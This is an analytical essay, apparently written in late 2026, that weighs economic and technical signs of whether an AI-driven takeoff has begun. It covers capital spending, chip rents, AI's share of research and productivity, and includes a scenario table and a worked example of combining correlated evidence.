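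This is very little evidence for the order as a whole. Investment, rents and OpenAI's revenue could have moved in six different orders, so the predicted one would occur by chance one time in six. Prices and productivity add almost nothing, because at this stage a series that lags looks the same as one that never responds. The dates are also imprecise. Investment had been accelerating since 2024, so it would have appeared to lead any change in capability in 2025 or 2026.

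An earlier episode fits less well. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Total capital spending by the five firms did not signal this acceleration in advance, since it fell slightly in 2023. The likely cause was a new method, because the change coincided with the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Companies could develop that method without first building many more data centres. Epoch AI sees the acceleration in three of four capability measures but not in the fourth, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

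Research that AI does alone came too late to have started either acceleration. In March 2026, a month after OpenAI's break and five months after Anthropic's, AI did only 1% of Anthropic's research and development on its own, and much of the work behind those models must have taken place before the breaks. AI that wrote code for human researchers may have sped up that work, and METR thinks AI probably drove much of Anthropic's gain, though it found no decisive evidence.

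nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), offers another cause. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and Anthropic may simply have been later to scale up training for reasoning. If AI assistance were driving a feedback loop, each company should speed up repeatedly. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that one jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. That leaves room for some help from AI, but less than a 1.9-fold acceleration suggests.

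### Four situations and what each predicts

Rising AI investment is compatible with at least four situations. The first is an investment boom without a takeoff, in which firms expect gains in capability or sales that do not happen. The second is the ordinary spread of a useful technology, in which AI repays the investment and raises productivity, as computers did, but does not speed up its own progress. The third is a takeoff that begins inside AI companies before the rest of the economy changes. The fourth is a takeoff across the economy, in which AI and machines produce more AI, machines and other goods with little human labour.

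| Sign | Investment boom | Ordinary spread | Takeoff inside AI companies | Takeoff across the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Surges on borrowed money, then falls | Grows in line with sales | Steady or rising | Accelerates, paid for out of AI income |
| Chip rents | Collapse as capacity opens | Fall as newer chips arrive | High, as research competes with customers | Rise steeply |
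| AI agents' share of research compute | Small | Rises slowly | Rises rapidly | Large |
| Software efficiency | Usual pace | Usual pace | At least twice the usual pace | Usual pace or faster |
| AI companies' revenue | Disappoints | Grows, but more slowly with size | May flatten if companies hold back chips or models | Accelerates beyond 1% of world output |
| Price of AI at fixed performance | Usual fall, or a faster one if firms sell at a loss | Usual fall | Falls faster | Stops falling |
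| Price of human cognitive work | Little change | Falls in some services | Little change at first | Falls in many services at once |
| Labour productivity | Little lasting gain | Grows perhaps 2–3% a year | Ordinary | Heads towards 9% a year |
| Capital's share along AI's supply chain | Flat, apart from swings in profits | Rises slowly | Flat | Rises towards 100% |

The situations can overlap. Investors could overbuild data centres in the same year that a takeoff begins inside the companies that rent them. If share prices then crashed, anyone watching only financial markets would miss the takeoff.

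Ordinary spread and a takeoff inside AI companies are the hardest pair to tell apart. They differ clearly in only three rows, and two of those concern figures that companies rarely publish. The third, the price of AI at fixed performance, is public but would change only after companies released new models. By contrast, a takeoff across the economy differs from ordinary spread in almost every row.

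### How much should three signs change your mind?

Each sign changes the odds that a takeoff has begun. If the signs are independent,

new odds = old odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

where L, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of seeing a sign if there is a takeoff divided by its probability if there is not.

Consider an observer in early October 2026 who gives a 10% chance that a takeoff has begun inside AI companies, or odds of 1 to 9. Capital spending has accelerated, chip rents have risen and the Nasdaq is about to set a record. The observer judges that each of these would happen 74% of the time in a takeoff and 42% of the time without one, so each ratio is 0.74/0.42, or 1.76. These numbers are only for illustration. Multiplying gives

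1/9 × 1.76 × 1.76 × 1.76 ≈ 0.61

which is a probability of 38%. Three unremarkable signs seem to have made a takeoff almost four times as likely.

That result is much too high if the signs share a cause. When investors are optimistic about AI, they bid up share prices, and companies use the cheap money to build data centres and rent chips. Suppose investors are optimistic 80% of the time in a takeoff and 40% of the time without one. If they are optimistic, each sign appears with a probability of 90%, and if not, 10%, whether or not a takeoff has begun. Each sign on its own still has probabilities of 74% and 42%, but the probabilities of seeing all three are

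with a takeoff: 0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.1³ = 0.583

without a takeoff: 0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.1³ = 0.292

The combined ratio is 2.0 instead of 5.5, and the probability rises from 10% to only 18%. More signs of the same kind would hardly raise the probability further. They can only show that investors are optimistic, and optimism is just twice as likely in a takeoff as without one, so the ratio cannot exceed 2.

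Ignoring a shared cause also makes an observer overreact to bad news. If share prices then fall, as they did in November, the probability drops from 38% to 13% under the first method. It drops only from 18% to 16% under the second, because investment and rents already suggest that investors are mostly optimistic.

In practice, each sign carries some information of its own. Chip rents also depend on customers, and capital spending also depends on what the largest firms know about unreleased models. The right answer under these assumptions is therefore probably between 18% and 38%. But a sign with a separate cause is much stronger evidence than another from the same group. If AI agents' share of research compute jumped, and such a jump were five times as likely in a takeoff as without one, the probability would rise from 18% to 53%.

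### Other lists of indicators

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also recommend combining several imperfect signals. They would track the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone, scores on privately held tests, and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. They would also track compute and capital investment, which they value because investors have their own money at stake. The worked example suggests that combining signals helps much less when they share a cause.

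The RAND review advises planners to revise their assumptions when certain triggers are met, such as AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks, or substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Trackers of economic data mostly lack such triggers. Anthropic's figure for research that AI did on its own was 26% in August 2026. If it kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would pass 50% in January 2027. That projection is crude. Anthropic's definition may also be stricter than RAND's, so the trigger could already be closer than it looks.

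Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator, whereas the table above lists it as coincident. AI's share of research is coincident with the capability of today's models, but it leads the gains that the research later produces. The review would also use different signs for different decisions, basing security measures on capability and help for workers on observed changes in jobs and productivity. This makes the delay in jobs and productivity data less of a problem.

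Chen's stress test of rapid AI adoption is about a different danger, in which AI works well but workers lose so much income that demand collapses. The model has three regimes, in which new tasks absorb displaced workers, labour's share of income settles at a lower level, or that share spirals towards zero as firms with weak sales replace still more staff. Chen derives 11 predictions and gives a condition that would refute each one.

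One of Chen's measures, "Ghost GDP", is the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of total labour income, which equals the proportional rate at which labour's share is falling. If labour's share is two thirds and falls by half a percentage point a year, close to the American trend that Nordhaus found after 2000, Ghost GDP is about 0.75 points. A positive figure is nothing new, so only a sharp increase would suggest that AI was the cause. Chen's scenario also complicates the four situations, because falling share prices and weak consumer spending would look like the end of an investment boom, even though output per hour would be rising while total wages fell.

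Any list of takeoff signs would be more useful if it also included evidence that would count against a takeoff, so that observers would know when to stop worrying. The claim that a takeoff has begun inside AI companies could fairly be rejected if AI did more than half of the research for a year and software efficiency improved no faster than before. The claim that one has begun across the economy could be rejected if, after several years of rapid growth in AI, its supply chain still needed as many hours of human work per unit of output as before.

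### The readings in December 2026

No economy-wide takeoff is visible. Productivity growth is ordinary, the price of human work has fallen in only a few services, and capital's share along the electronics supply chain was flat when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab graded it in July. These signs lag, and the latest figures do not yet cover the autumn, so they cannot rule out a change that began in the past few months. But a takeoff of this kind should also have pushed chip rents up steeply, and their rise had slowed by October.

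An investment boom remains possible. Customers are filling new data centres, which rules out the simplest form, where capacity sits idle. But the largest builders' free cash flow has shrunk and chip shares fell sharply in the autumn, so firms may be building too much of something useful, as railway companies once did.

The ordinary spread of AI explains most of the public data. AI companies' sales are large but grew more slowly in the third quarter, the price of AI is falling at about its usual pace, and job losses are concentrated among young workers in exposed occupations. Ordinary spread is a weaker explanation for what AI companies report about themselves. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times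 as much code a day as they did before AI, and Thomas Kwa argues in an entry on METR's *Notes* that this implies coding agents more than double an individual researcher's productivity. Neither figure shows that research as a whole has sped up to the same extent.

A takeoff inside AI companies therefore also remains possible. The threshold suggested earlier was twice the usual pace of software efficiency gains for two half-years in a row. METR's 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic is close to that but measures test scores, which also rise when a company trains larger models. OpenAI's loss has fallen fast enough, but only since February 2026, so the second half-year ends in February 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' research abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so outside tests may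 not show by then whether a takeoff has begun.

OpenAI could narrow the possibilities with data it already has. Raschka would like it to redraw its loss chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of time. If recent models reach a much lower loss than the old trend predicts for the same compute, better software or data explains the break. If they follow the old trend, OpenAI just trained larger models, and the sevenfold acceleration resulted from its spending.
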